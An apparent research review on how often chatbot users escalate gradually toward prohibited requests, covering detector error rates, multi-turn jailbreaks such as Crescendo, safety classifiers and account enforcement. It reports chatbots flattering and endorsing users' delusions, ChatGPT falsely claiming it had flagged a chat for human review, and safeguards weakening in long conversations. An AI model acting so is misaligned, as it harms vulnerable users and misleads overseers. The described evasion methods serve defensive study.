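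OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates for users instead of conversations. OpenAI estimated that, among people active in a given week, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap somewhat. The 0.07% figure is close to Anthropic's 0.076% only by coincidence, because Anthropic's figure is a share of conversations and describes mainly Claude's replies, not the state of users. OpenAI's figures don't show whether the signs were present from the first message or emerged later.

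### Companion chats posted on Reddit

Flagged content is far more common in the conversations that Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) studied in *Illusions of Intimacy*. They extracted more than 30,000 dialogues from screenshots that users posted in 2022 and 2023 on Reddit forums about companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI. In 26.78% of the dialogues, OpenAI's moderation classifier gave at least one message a score above 0.5 for sexual content, violence, harassment or self-harm.

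The 26.78% is a share of what people post, and they tend to post what is shocking or funny. If 10% of all companion chats contained such content, people would need to be only about three times as likely to post those chats as others to produce that figure. If the true share were 1%, they would need to be about 36 times as likely. Nobody knows the real ratio, so the figure is compatible with almost any prevalence. Chu and colleagues warn that their collection over-represents extreme exchanges.

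The screenshots are also too short to show where a conversation began. The median dialogue has five messages, or two or three turns, and the first message shown may be the hundredth in the chat. A flagged message could therefore be the user's opening request or the end of a long build-up.

Chu and colleagues conclude that users overwhelmingly initiate the harmful content. Their counts of "first spikes" (the first messages to score above 0.5) support this only for the first position in the excerpt.

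| Category | First position: user | First position: chatbot | Positions 2–4: user | Positions 2–4: chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 674 | 383 | 594 | 879 |
| Violence | 662 | 623 | 814 | 1,286 |
| Harassment | 827 | 679 | 1,120 | 1,660 |
| Self-harm | 48 | 14 | 116 | 56 |

Across all four positions, self-harm is the only category in which users sent clearly more harmful messages than chatbots. The two sent about the same number for sexual content, and chatbots sent more for violence and harassment. Much of that difference arises because chatbots sent about 20% more messages overall. Users may still have started most of these exchanges before the screenshot begins.

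The evidence on how chatbots replied to users' flagged messages is somewhat clearer. Chu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to classify the replies, and it labeled roughly 60–70% of those to sexual and violent messages as playing along. Human raters agreed with its labels only 61.3% of the time. Users who are role-playing also want the chatbot to play along. In one of the paper's examples of violence, a user tells the chatbot that they have murdered its family, and the chatbot responds in character with outrage.

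### Logs from people who reported harm

Allan Brooks, a Canadian entrepreneur, had no apparent prohibited goal when he started using ChatGPT. According to his *Amended Complaint* (2025) against OpenAI, he used it for nearly two years to draft emails and help with work. In May 2025, he had a delusional episode that lasted almost a month. ChatGPT told him that the world's fate was in his hands and that he had discovered critical security flaws in the internet, and it urged him to alert government agencies.

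Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher (Fortune, 2025), analysed the transcripts, which run to over a million words, with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. He used publicly available classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT to study emotional well-being. Futurism reports that they marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness. The first figure comes from a sample of 200 messages, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*.

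These scores describe the chatbot's side of the conversation. There are no scores for ordinary chats or for the two years before the episode to compare them with, so they don't show that ChatGPT became more agreeable as Brooks became more deluded. Nor do they show that OpenAI received a warning at the time, because Adler ran the classifiers himself afterward. ChatGPT told Brooks that it had reported their conversation for human review, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot do this.

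Brooks's case shows that ordinary use can turn into a harmful conversation, but not how often. A search of his messages for prohibited requests might have found very little. By contrast, the complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit cited in *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), alleges that a teenager first used ChatGPT for homework, came to confide in it and eventually asked it for help with suicide. If that is accurate, the teenager drifted into making a prohibited request without planning to, though probably over many conversations.

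*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes logs from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, with a median of 14 messages, or about seven turns, per conversation. An automated annotator found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages and found that 21.2% of the chatbots' messages misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. These rates can't be applied to chatbot users in general, because the researchers recruited people who reported harm and left out logs without signs of delusion.

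Two of the 19 cases show why it is hard to separate drift from planning. One person began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character. Another engaged in sexual role-play and asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted the message it supplied into many later conversations. Someone reading only those later logs would see the opening message as a deliberate attempt to get around restrictions, even if the user's wish to do so had grown out of earlier chats.

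Moore and colleagues also found that conversations continued more than twice as long on average after the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who talk for longer may be more inclined to it. When the user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, so the chatbot at least joined in the escalation.

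Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same group to estimate how much each side contributed. Chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3%. The statistical model treats every such message as a push that makes later endorsements more likely and then fades:

push after *k* turns = β × e^(−λ*k*)

Here β is a push's initial strength and λ is how fast it fades. Pushes that come close together add up, so a weak push that lasts can matter more than a strong one that fades quickly.

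| Whose messages influence whose | Initial strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's on the chatbot's | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot's on the user's | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User's on their own later ones | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot's on its own later ones | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The strengths and averages are in log-odds, so the last average, 1.09, means roughly triple the odds of another endorsement. Users pushed most sharply, but the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies did the most to sustain a delusion. A version of the model without chatbot influence on users fitted the logs clearly worse.

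This is good evidence that the chatbots did more than echo their users, at least for these 19 people, but it doesn't prove that the chatbots caused the delusions. One message can predict another because something outside the log, such as a sleepless night, affected both. The human raters used to check the annotations also agreed with each other only moderately.

### Simulated users and their four paths

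*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* uses simulated users, because it would be unethical to give vulnerable people worse replies to see what happens. A Claude model played 30 kinds of user, each combining one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, with one of six aims, such as seeking validation or emotional dependence. Each kind talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another model rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour.

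The average rating rose most steeply over successive turns for simulated users with mania or psychosis. As with the rise in insults within real sessions, the average combines different paths, which the researchers sorted into four groups: low risk, gradual escalation, early escalation, and recovery.

The sizes of these groups don't measure how common each is in real conversations. Every kind of user had equal weight, so users with simulated psychosis or mania account for 40% of the conversations, whereas OpenAI saw possible signs of either in 0.07% of weekly users. The models playing the users were also told to provoke a safety failure, so they had a plan even though the people they played did not. A conversation ended once the model playing the user judged that it had succeeded.

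The simulated users also had instructions not to ask directly for step-by-step help with self-harm, violence or illegal activity, so the paths show the chatbot's behaviour rather than escalating requests. Scores varied greatly between chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, almost the lowest possible score, GPT-5 came next at 3.02, and Grok 4 scored worst. Most newer versions did better than their predecessors, and all nine models are now old.

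The simulation's main advantage is that the researchers could change one message and rerun the conversation. In one experiment, they softened the user message just before the first reply rated 7 or higher, which made the new reply less concerning. In a second, they kept the user's message and replaced the bad reply with a safer one. The chatbot's next reply improved, and a difference remained detectable over five subsequent turns. Both the user and the chatbot therefore affected the course of the conversation, and a bad reply affected later turns, which agrees with what Mehta and colleagues found in real logs.

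### Do safeguards weaken as a conversation grows?

A chatbot can also become less safe when the user isn't escalating. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training "may degrade" in long ones. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages. The user's intent could be the same throughout, so a rise in prohibited output over a long conversation isn't by itself evidence that the user's requests got worse.

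Two months later, OpenAI reported that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that new training had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. A model that already responded safely 95% of the time could not improve by 50%, so the second tests must have been harder or scored differently. OpenAI says that cases where risk emerges over time are uncommon, but gives no rate for them in real traffic.

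Huang and colleagues looked for milder lapses in WildChat, such as flattery, claims to have feelings and failure to disclose being an AI. They found 229 conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT lapsed only after its first reply. With the same filters, they found 322 opening messages that drew a lapse in the first reply. The filters kept only casual English conversation and removed near-duplicates, so these counts can't be used to calculate a rate. Still, chatbots' lapses seem less concentrated at the start than users' flagged messages are, perhaps because a chatbot's behaviour depends partly on the earlier turns.

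Current models still have the problem. Huang and colleagues gave 16 models the 229 conversations and had each model write its own reply at every turn. Grok 4.7, released in September 2026, did best, but it lapsed at least once in 39% of the conversations, compared with 32% of the single opening messages in the main test. All 15 models tested both ways did worse on the longer conversations. The researchers note that part of the increase comes from models having several chances to fail in each conversation.

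## How much escalation could these measurements miss?

The counts from public logs could miss most gradual escalation, and no published study supports a good estimate of how much. The counts are too high when detectors flag innocent text, but they can also miss escalations in which each message looks harmless, or which continue in a conversation that the log doesn't connect to the first. Correcting for these errors requires knowing how often a detector catches real escalations. So far, researchers have tested detectors on synthetic attacks and on attacks by people asked to carry them out, which may look quite different from real ones.

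### An audit of two detectors

The limits on late onset calculated earlier depend on Zeng and colleagues' two detectors, a lexicon of hostile phrases and OpenAI's moderation labels. To audit the lexicon, they sampled up to 80 flagged messages per category and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether each user was really insulting, threatening or pressuring the chatbot. The table gives the precision, the share of flags that were correct.

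| Lexicon category | Messages judged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak phrases | 74 | 82.4% |
| Pressure for sexual content | 78 | 73.1% |
| Threats | 73 | 49.3% |
| False claims of authority | 23 | 39.1% |
| Insults | 70 | 30.0% |
| Aggressive demands | 79 | 16.5% |
| Profanity | 78 | 11.5% |
| Identity hate | 76 | 1.3% |

False alarms included quoted text, fiction and code. Adjusting for precision reduced the estimated rate of hostility and pressure aimed at the chatbot from 3.00% of user messages to 0.90%. The judge was only partly checked, because the author who relabelled some of its decisions covered only one lexicon category, profanity.

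These false alarms probably inflate the late-onset figures. By the twelfth turn, insults, threats and profanity together outnumber jailbreak phrases and demands. Profanity makes up most of the first group, and only about one in nine profanity flags was correct, so many apparent late onsets could be characters swearing in stories.

In the much smaller audit of missed cases, one author read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found four that at least one detector should have caught. Three were templates for requesting forbidden content or pressing the chatbot into role-play, and in the fourth the user pushed for explicit role-play. The four are 13.8% of the messages read, with a 95% interval from 5.5% to 30.6%.

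This percentage implies that the detectors missed a much larger percentage of all cases, because about 95% of user messages are unflagged. If 13.8% of those were missed cases, the detectors caught at most 27% of all cases, even if every flag was correct. At the two ends of the interval, the maximum would be 49% or 15%. These figures are rough because the 29 messages weren't a random sample, but they give no reason to think that the detectors catch nearly everything.

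### Correcting a count for a detector's errors

Researchers who know a detector's error rates can correct its count. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen introduced in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

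Applied to gradual escalation, the terms are:

- The **flagged rate** is the share of all conversations that the detector flags.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of real escalations that it flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of all other conversations that it correctly leaves alone, so 1 − specificity is the false-positive rate.

Every flag is either a correct detection or a false alarm, so the flagged rate equals sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate). Solving for the true rate gives the correction formula.

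Suppose a detector flags 1% of conversations and has a sensitivity of 60%. The estimate then depends heavily on its specificity.

| Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.67% |
| 99.9% | 1.50% |
| 99.5% | 0.84% |
| 99% | 0% |
| 98.5% | −0.85% |

At 99% specificity, false alarms would account for all the flags. Below that, the formula gives a negative rate, which is meaningless, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. Sensitivity has less effect here. Halving it to 30% at a specificity of 99.5% roughly doubles the estimate, to 1.69%, whereas lowering specificity by half a percentage point reduces the estimate to zero. The correction also becomes unstable if sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains, because the denominator is then close to zero.

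Measuring specificity accurately enough takes a lot of work. If researchers tested the detector on 1,000 ordinary conversations and it flagged five, they would estimate a specificity of 99.5%, but the 95% interval would run from about 98.8% to 99.8%. Within that interval, the corrected rate could be anything from zero to 1.3%.

The detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* has a sensitivity of 92.1% and a false-positive rate of 2.8%, better than Claude Opus 4.7's results on the same test. Attacks made up 42% of the test conversations, and 95.9% of the detector's flags were correct. In the invented example from the first section, 500 of 1,000,000 conversations escalated gradually. With the same error rates, the detector would flag 460 of those and about 28,000 others, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. The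 formula would recover the true rate of 0.05% if the error rates were known exactly, but assuming a false-positive rate of 2.7% instead of 2.8% would more than triple the estimate.

Rare behaviour therefore can't be counted reliably without an extremely precise detector or people to check the results. Reviewers could measure precision by reading a random sample of the flagged conversations. To estimate how many escalations the detector missed, they would also have to read many unflagged ones. Finding no escalations in 3,000 of those would only show that the rate among unflagged conversations was below about 0.1%, and that limit is twice the true rate in the example.

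Replacing the reviewers with a language model can also leave problems undetected or mislabeled, as Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) show for a food-ordering chatbot in *Catching One in Five*. The system's automated pass-or-fail check failed none of 100 test conversations, but human review confirmed 23 defects in them. In a set of 220, a language-model judge noted 114 problems with carts or order confirmations but filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because its form had no suitable category. The pass-or-fail check also did not use the judge's scores. The correction cannot help when a detector flags nothing. Labels for chat logs could fail in the same way if they have no category for gradual escalation, although ordering coffee is very different from misuse.

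### Escalation that no single message reveals

OpenAI's classifier scored each message in LMSYS-Chat-1M separately from the rest of its conversation. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) define a failure in which the conversation as a whole breaks the policy and a score that used the history would cross the alarm threshold, but every turn scored alone stays below it. A search for flagged messages misses all such conversations, which lowers the estimate.

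Successful attacks can fit this description very well. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues (2026) ran an automated version of Crescendo against a small Llama model and compared the 149 confirmed successes with 2,000 ordinary WildChat conversations. Llama Guard 3, Meta's moderation model, scored each user message alone, and they took the highest score in each conversation. A randomly chosen attack outscored a randomly chosen ordinary conversation only 14% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Anyone who looked for escalation by reading the highest-scoring conversations first would reach most of these attacks only after reading most of the ordinary conversations.

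The attackers mostly wrote in neutral, formal language and seldom stated the harmful request outright. The prohibited material appeared in the replies, which Llama Guard is designed to classify but was not given in this test. A log study that also scored replies should therefore find more escalation. Creo and colleagues scored replies, but their count of attempts excluded every conversation in which the user's own text wasn't toxic.

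Conversations that drift toward emotional harm pose the same problem. Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do You Feel Comfortable?* that a chatbot can gradually deepen a user's distress without any toxic wording for a filter to detect.

A detector that reads the whole conversation won't necessarily find what a message-by-message search missed. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), adding the user's earlier messages reduced one detector's false-positive rate from 51% to 22% and slightly reduced the share of attacks it missed. But the detector Sheta and colleagues studied worked best on single messages when it used Llama and on the full history when it used Qwen. They suggest that harmless messages diluted the warning signs in the Llama tests.

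### Do multi-turn detectors work on real conversations?

Detectors built for multi-turn attacks often do much worse on real conversations than on synthetic ones. Sheta and colleagues tested a detector that compares how a message would change a model's parameters with how known unsafe requests would change them. They first set its threshold using human-written attacks and 183 harmless conversations that Gemini generated on topics such as cooking and travel. At that threshold, the detector wrongly flagged 8.7% of the synthetic harmless conversations, but it flagged 90.9% of the 2,000 real conversations from WildChat.

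Some of the WildChat flags may have been correct, because the researchers deliberately left jailbreak templates in the sample, but these templates probably explain only a small part of the rise. Real users role-play, write about sensitive subjects and paste in technical instructions, so their harmless conversations look much more like attacks than polite questions about cooking do.

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) reports a similar gap. Its detector could read the chatbot's replies and was set to wrongly stop 5% of harmless conversations. It missed 3–13% of synthetic attacks. For attacks built from Scale's human-written prompts, with WildChat as the harmless comparison, it missed 20% when the target model had its normal safety behaviour and 47% when the researchers had instructed the model to comply. Both the attacks and the harmless conversations changed between these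 tests, so the results don't show which caused the gap. But the choice of harmless conversations clearly matters, because GPT-4.1, also tested as a detector, flagged none of the synthetic ones and 13–14% of those from WildChat.

Some evidence, however, suggests that a detector trained on synthetic conversations can work on text that people wrote. Mishra and colleagues trained a detector only on synthetic conversations and tested it on 750 attacks that they describe as human-written and 222 harmless conversations that users had shared. The detector scored an attack higher than a harmless conversation 92% of the time. But every conversation in the test had three user messages, so the test did not cover long escalations. When the researchers left one of three kinds of attack out of training, the detector ranked attacks of that kind below harmless conversations in two of the three cases. One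 version of the detector also flagged 20% of ordinary shared conversations, though another flagged none.

This dependence on the training examples is a particular problem for gradual escalation. The detector with 92.1% sensitivity was trained and tested on generated escalating conversations because existing collections contained too few examples. Duplicates between the training and test sets were removed, but the detector may still have learned features of generated text that real users' conversations don't share. If so, its sensitivity to real escalation is lower than 92.1%, and a correction that used the published figure would underestimate how often users escalate.

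Estimates of how often users escalate could differ several-fold depending on the detector used. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran nine existing detectors on 210 multi-turn attacks. The share caught ranged from 11% for one of Microsoft's products to 61% for a small open model. Even with false alarms removed, those rates would imply about nine escalations for every one the Microsoft product detected, and 1.6 for every one the open model detected. Their own detector caught 83%, but they work for Highflame, the company developing it, and they chose the test. The test doesn't measure how well detectors catch unplanned drift, because every attack in it had a harmful goal from the start.

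### Who and what the logs leave out

Even a perfect detector would miss information that isn't in the log, such as which chats belong to the same user. Zeng and colleagues note that the release of LMSYS-Chat-1M they used has no user identifiers, so nobody can link the chats when an escalation continues in a new one. Even a provider may be unable to link them if the user opens new accounts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, found that none of the ten defences they tested could stop tasks split across unlinked identities without denying too many legitimate requests. Missing escalations that span chats or accounts lowers the estimate.

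Collecting conversations on a testing site has a less clear effect. People who come to test a chatbot's limits probably inflate the number of prohibited requests. But many of them arrive with a ready-made jailbreak or choose a permissive model, so they don't need to escalate gradually. Data from a testing site could therefore overstate how often people make prohibited requests and understate the share of those people who get there gradually.

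Consent notices probably lower the estimate too, because people planning a crime have good reason to avoid a site that may publish what they write. No study of these logs measures how many stay away. If notices deterred nine in ten of the users who would have escalated and nobody else, the true rate would be about ten times the rate in the log. Collections of shared links don't depend on users accepting such a notice, but a user with something to hide is unlikely to create a public link to the conversation.

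The main logs predate stricter models, which give users a reason to approach a request gradually but also a reason to give up or go elsewhere, so the estimate could be too low or too high. The logs also mostly predate agents, which can carry out a long task from a single instruction. A user may send an agent a few messages while it takes hundreds of steps, and any build-up toward harm could occur in those steps. A count based on user messages would miss that build-up, but it would be gradual escalation as defined here only if the user's own requests had moved toward something prohibited.

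## Which defences does the evidence favour?

The best-supported defence is to judge each reply together with the conversation that led to it, at least for the most dangerous subjects. Anthropic's tests suggest that this can take little computing power and seldom interrupts ordinary users. It also works against direct requests, so it is worth using even if gradual escalation is rare. Monitoring accounts makes sense too, because people often start a new chat after a refusal, but there is much less evidence of how well it works.

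### How rare can escalation be and still matter?

To decide which approach to defend against first, a provider needs to know more than how often people try each one:

expected harm = conversations × attempt rate × success rate × severity

Severity here means the average harm that one prohibited answer adds to what the user could have done without it.

Suppose GPT-5.4 receives 9,000 direct prohibited requests and 1,000 gradual escalations. At the success rates Conley and Chang measured, 2.74% for single-turn attempts and 24.68% for multi-turn attempts, each group would produce about 247 harmful answers. Gradual escalations succeed nine times as often, so they produce as many harmful answers as direct requests when they are one-ninth as common.

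The break-even point is the single-turn rate divided by the multi-turn rate, and it varies greatly between models.

| Model | Gradual attempts that yield as many harmful answers as 100 direct requests |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 55 |
| Nova Lite | 220 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 432 |

The result reverses for the two Nova models, where gradual attempts would have to be more common than direct ones to do as much harm.

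The ninefold advantage on GPT-5.4 probably overstates how much gradual escalation helps real users. The multi-turn rate combines gradual escalation with four strategies that generally worked better, and ten independent single-message tries would succeed about as often. A user who keeps making direct requests might therefore do as much harm as one who escalates.

Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn attacks also differed in ways other than length. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a study of attacks on models in medical settings, offers a cleaner example of a reversal because the same attacking model faced both targets. On the first turn, GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe answers 34.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 31.8%. By the fourth turn, the rate had risen to 78.8% for GPT-4.1-mini and fallen to 4.1% for Claude. The riskier stage of a conversation therefore depended on the model. However, about half of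 the attacker's second messages only restated the request, so much of the attack was persistence rather than gradual escalation.

A few very harmful answers can matter more than many mildly harmful ones. If the answers obtained by gradual escalation were 100 times as harmful as the others, ten escalations would do as much harm as 9,000 direct requests to GPT-5.4. That could happen if the escalating users wanted help with a weapon and the direct ones wanted insults. But there is no evidence in the logs that people who escalate want worse things than people who ask outright. The novelist in the first section, for example, only wants a love scene. A provider should therefore apply the rule to each subject separately, since an overall average would hide the few requests that could do the most damage.

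The public logs don't show whether real traffic falls above or below the break-even point. By the middle estimate for LMSYS-Chat-1M, detectors flagged about 5.5% of conversations at the opening and another 1.3% later. Gradual escalations would have to make up nearly half of the later group to reach the break-even point, which is one-ninth of the 5.5%. That is possible. Many of the later flags are for insults or are false alarms, but the detectors also miss escalations in mild language.

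### What each defence has to work with

Defences differ in how much of a user's activity they examine.

| Defence | What it examines | What it is best placed to stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening single messages | One message at a time | Direct requests and pasted jailbreaks | Escalation in harmless-looking steps |
| Conversation-level screening | A message or reply with the earlier turns | Gradual escalation and disguised requests | Attempts that continue in another chat |
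| Account-level monitoring | One user's conversations over time | Repeated attempts and task splitting | New accounts and other companies' models |
| Support for users in distress | Signs of crisis, in one chat or several | Drift towards self-harm | Misuse by people who aren't in distress |

Screening single messages is a sensible first step, since at least seven in ten flagged conversations in the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M were flagged at the opening. It is also fast and takes little compute. The remaining question is how much a provider gains by screening each message together with the rest of the conversation.

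Adding up suspicious messages is not enough. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, designed a filter that needs no language model. It searches each user message for suspicious phrases and combines the scores:

conversation score = highest message score + 0.45 × share of messages with a match + bonuses

The filter adds bonuses for matches of several kinds, rising scores and near-identical messages, and it blocks any conversation that scores 0.7 or more. Four messages that each score 0.5 therefore bring the conversation to 0.95, and the filter blocks it. A simple average would stay at 0.5 however long the user persisted.

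The filter caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the ordinary conversations. Corll had assembled nearly all of those attacks from phrases in a jailbreak collection. The filter caught none of a separate set of attacks that escalated in innocuous language, because every term in its formula is zero when no message contains a suspicious phrase. Corll concludes that recognising this kind of escalation requires a model that understands the meaning of the conversation.

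Even a model may not use the conversation history well. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, one detector flagged every conversation, including harmless ones, whether or not it was given the history.

### Anthropic's classifiers

The strongest evidence for screening in context comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic trains these classifiers on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what content on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is harmful. The previous version checked the user's input and the model's output separately. Some attackers got past it by scattering a harmful request through a longer text, and others by having the model disguise its answer.

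In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two checks with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply in the context of the conversation as the model writes it. They then invited people to attack it. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

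The exchange classifier had 0.00885 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, compared with 0.01871 for the previous version, but cost about 50% more to run. Later versions were cheaper to run.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per thousand queries | Running cost, previous version = 100 | Live queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 13 | 0.01871 | 100 | 0.073% |
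| Exchange classifier | 2 | 0.00885 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 0.00878 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 1 | 0.00505 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Most of the compute savings come from checking in two stages. In the production version, a linear probe, which is a test that uses very little compute, monitors the chatbot's internal activity. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more compute, and the system combines the two scores.

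Anthropic measured the flag rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. A shadow deployment records what a system would have blocked without blocking anything. Anthropic's original classifiers had flagged 0.38%.

The improvement in robustness is less certain than the improvement in cost, because the rates depend on few successful attacks. If the exchange classifier and the previous version were equally vulnerable, attackers would find two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time, given the number of queries each received. The time needed to find the worst attacks also suggests that robustness improved. Four attacks on the previous version answered all eight questions in at least half the detail, and took 27 hours on average to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did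 so, and it took 100 hours. Nobody found one for the production version in roughly 1,700 hours.

These tests also don't show how well the classifiers stop gradual escalation, because Cunningham and colleagues counted successful attacks of every kind together. Reading replies in context should help, since the prohibited material in a successful escalation often appears only in the reply. But the tests covered one group of subjects, whose content is fairly easy to recognise. Classifiers that had to distinguish permitted love scenes from forbidden ones could raise far more false alarms.

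### When most flags are wrong

False alarms limit what a provider can do with a flag, as well as how accurately researchers can count escalations. A detector's precision depends on how common the behaviour is:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

If 1% of a million conversations are prohibited, a detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others will make 9,900 correct flags and 9,900 wrong ones, so half its flags are right. If only 0.1% are prohibited, it will make 990 correct flags and 9,990 wrong ones, so only about 9% are right. Lowering the false-positive rate can raise the share of correct flags much more than catching the remaining 1% of prohibited conversations could.

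| Prevalence | Precision with 1% false positives | Precision with 0.05% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 66% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 17% |

Even if every flag from Anthropic's production classifier was wrong, the classifier would have flagged only about 0.05% of harmless queries. This suggests that the lower false-positive rate is achievable on at least some subjects.

Corll's filter, like the escalation detector discussed earlier, would be much less precise in use than in testing. In a test where 5.5% of conversations were attacks, 81.5% of the conversations it flagged were attacks, a precision Corll considers good enough for production. If only 0.1% of conversations were attacks, the same error rates would give a precision of about 7%. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same problem with a detector that ranked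 an attack above a harmless case 88% of the time. When 2% of cases were attacks, the detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every correct one, and at 0.1% its precision would be 0.4%.

The false-positive rate can change with small choices in testing. The 20% rate that Mishra and colleagues reported for one detector came from setting its threshold with a paraphrased version of their benchmark. With the original version, the rate was 11.6%.

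A second check can remove many of the false flags. If the 10,980 flags in the 0.1% example went to another detector with the same error rates, and the two made mistakes independently, precision would rise from 9% to about 91%. Real detectors tend to make some of the same mistakes, which is one reason to combine different kinds. Cunningham and colleagues found less agreement between the scores of their probe and an external classifier than between the scores of two external classifiers.

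A person can also do the second check, but reviewing 10,980 flags at five minutes each would take 915 hours. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that already can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. A more precise detector saves reviewers time. OpenAI's new classifier for images of child sexual abuse flagged 48% fewer images in early tests while catching as many abusive ones, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026).

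People who receive mostly false alarms may also learn to ignore them. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to tools that predict violence by people awaiting trial. It cites a study in which one such tool barely changed how often courts detained people, and suggests that judges may have sensed how little information a "high-risk" label gave them.

At 9% precision, a flag could justify a second check or a more cautious reply, but not a ban.

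### Warnings, suspensions and bans

Account-level monitoring can connect attempts that look unrelated when each chat is reviewed alone. This matters because users do much of their retrying in new conversations, and the clearest cases of task splitting in providers' misuse reports spanned several sessions.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles violations on ChatGPT. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then read the surrounding conversation and look for patterns over time. If they find a serious violation, OpenAI may close the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. If a conversation suggests an imminent and credible threat to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

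Penalties can increase with repetition. OpenAI already considered a user's record in its moderation in 2024. Since November 2026, users who ask ChatGPT for material that sexualises children see a warning directing them to specialised support and lose access for 24 hours. Repeat offenders risk permanent removal. ChatGPT can also end chats in which someone seems to be fixating on violence, and several such chats may get the account temporarily paused, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). OpenAI tells parents of teenagers with linked accounts about violations of its violence policies, according to Moon's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (2026).

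Some rules make sense only for repeated behaviour. From 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy forbids sustained, needless cruelty towards its models, but not ordinary frustration or dark fiction. Kimmins (2026) notes in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* that it isn't clear how Anthropic will tell cruelty from frustration. Ending the conversation remains the main way to enforce the rule.

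False alarms accumulate over an account's history, which makes automatic bans risky. Someone who has 100 harmless conversations would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag from a detector with a 1% false-positive rate. Requiring three flags before acting would lower the chance to 8% if the errors were independent. They usually aren't, since a novelist who writes about violence every day would set off the same detector repeatedly. Graduated penalties limit the damage, because a mistaken warning harms the user much less than a mistaken ban.

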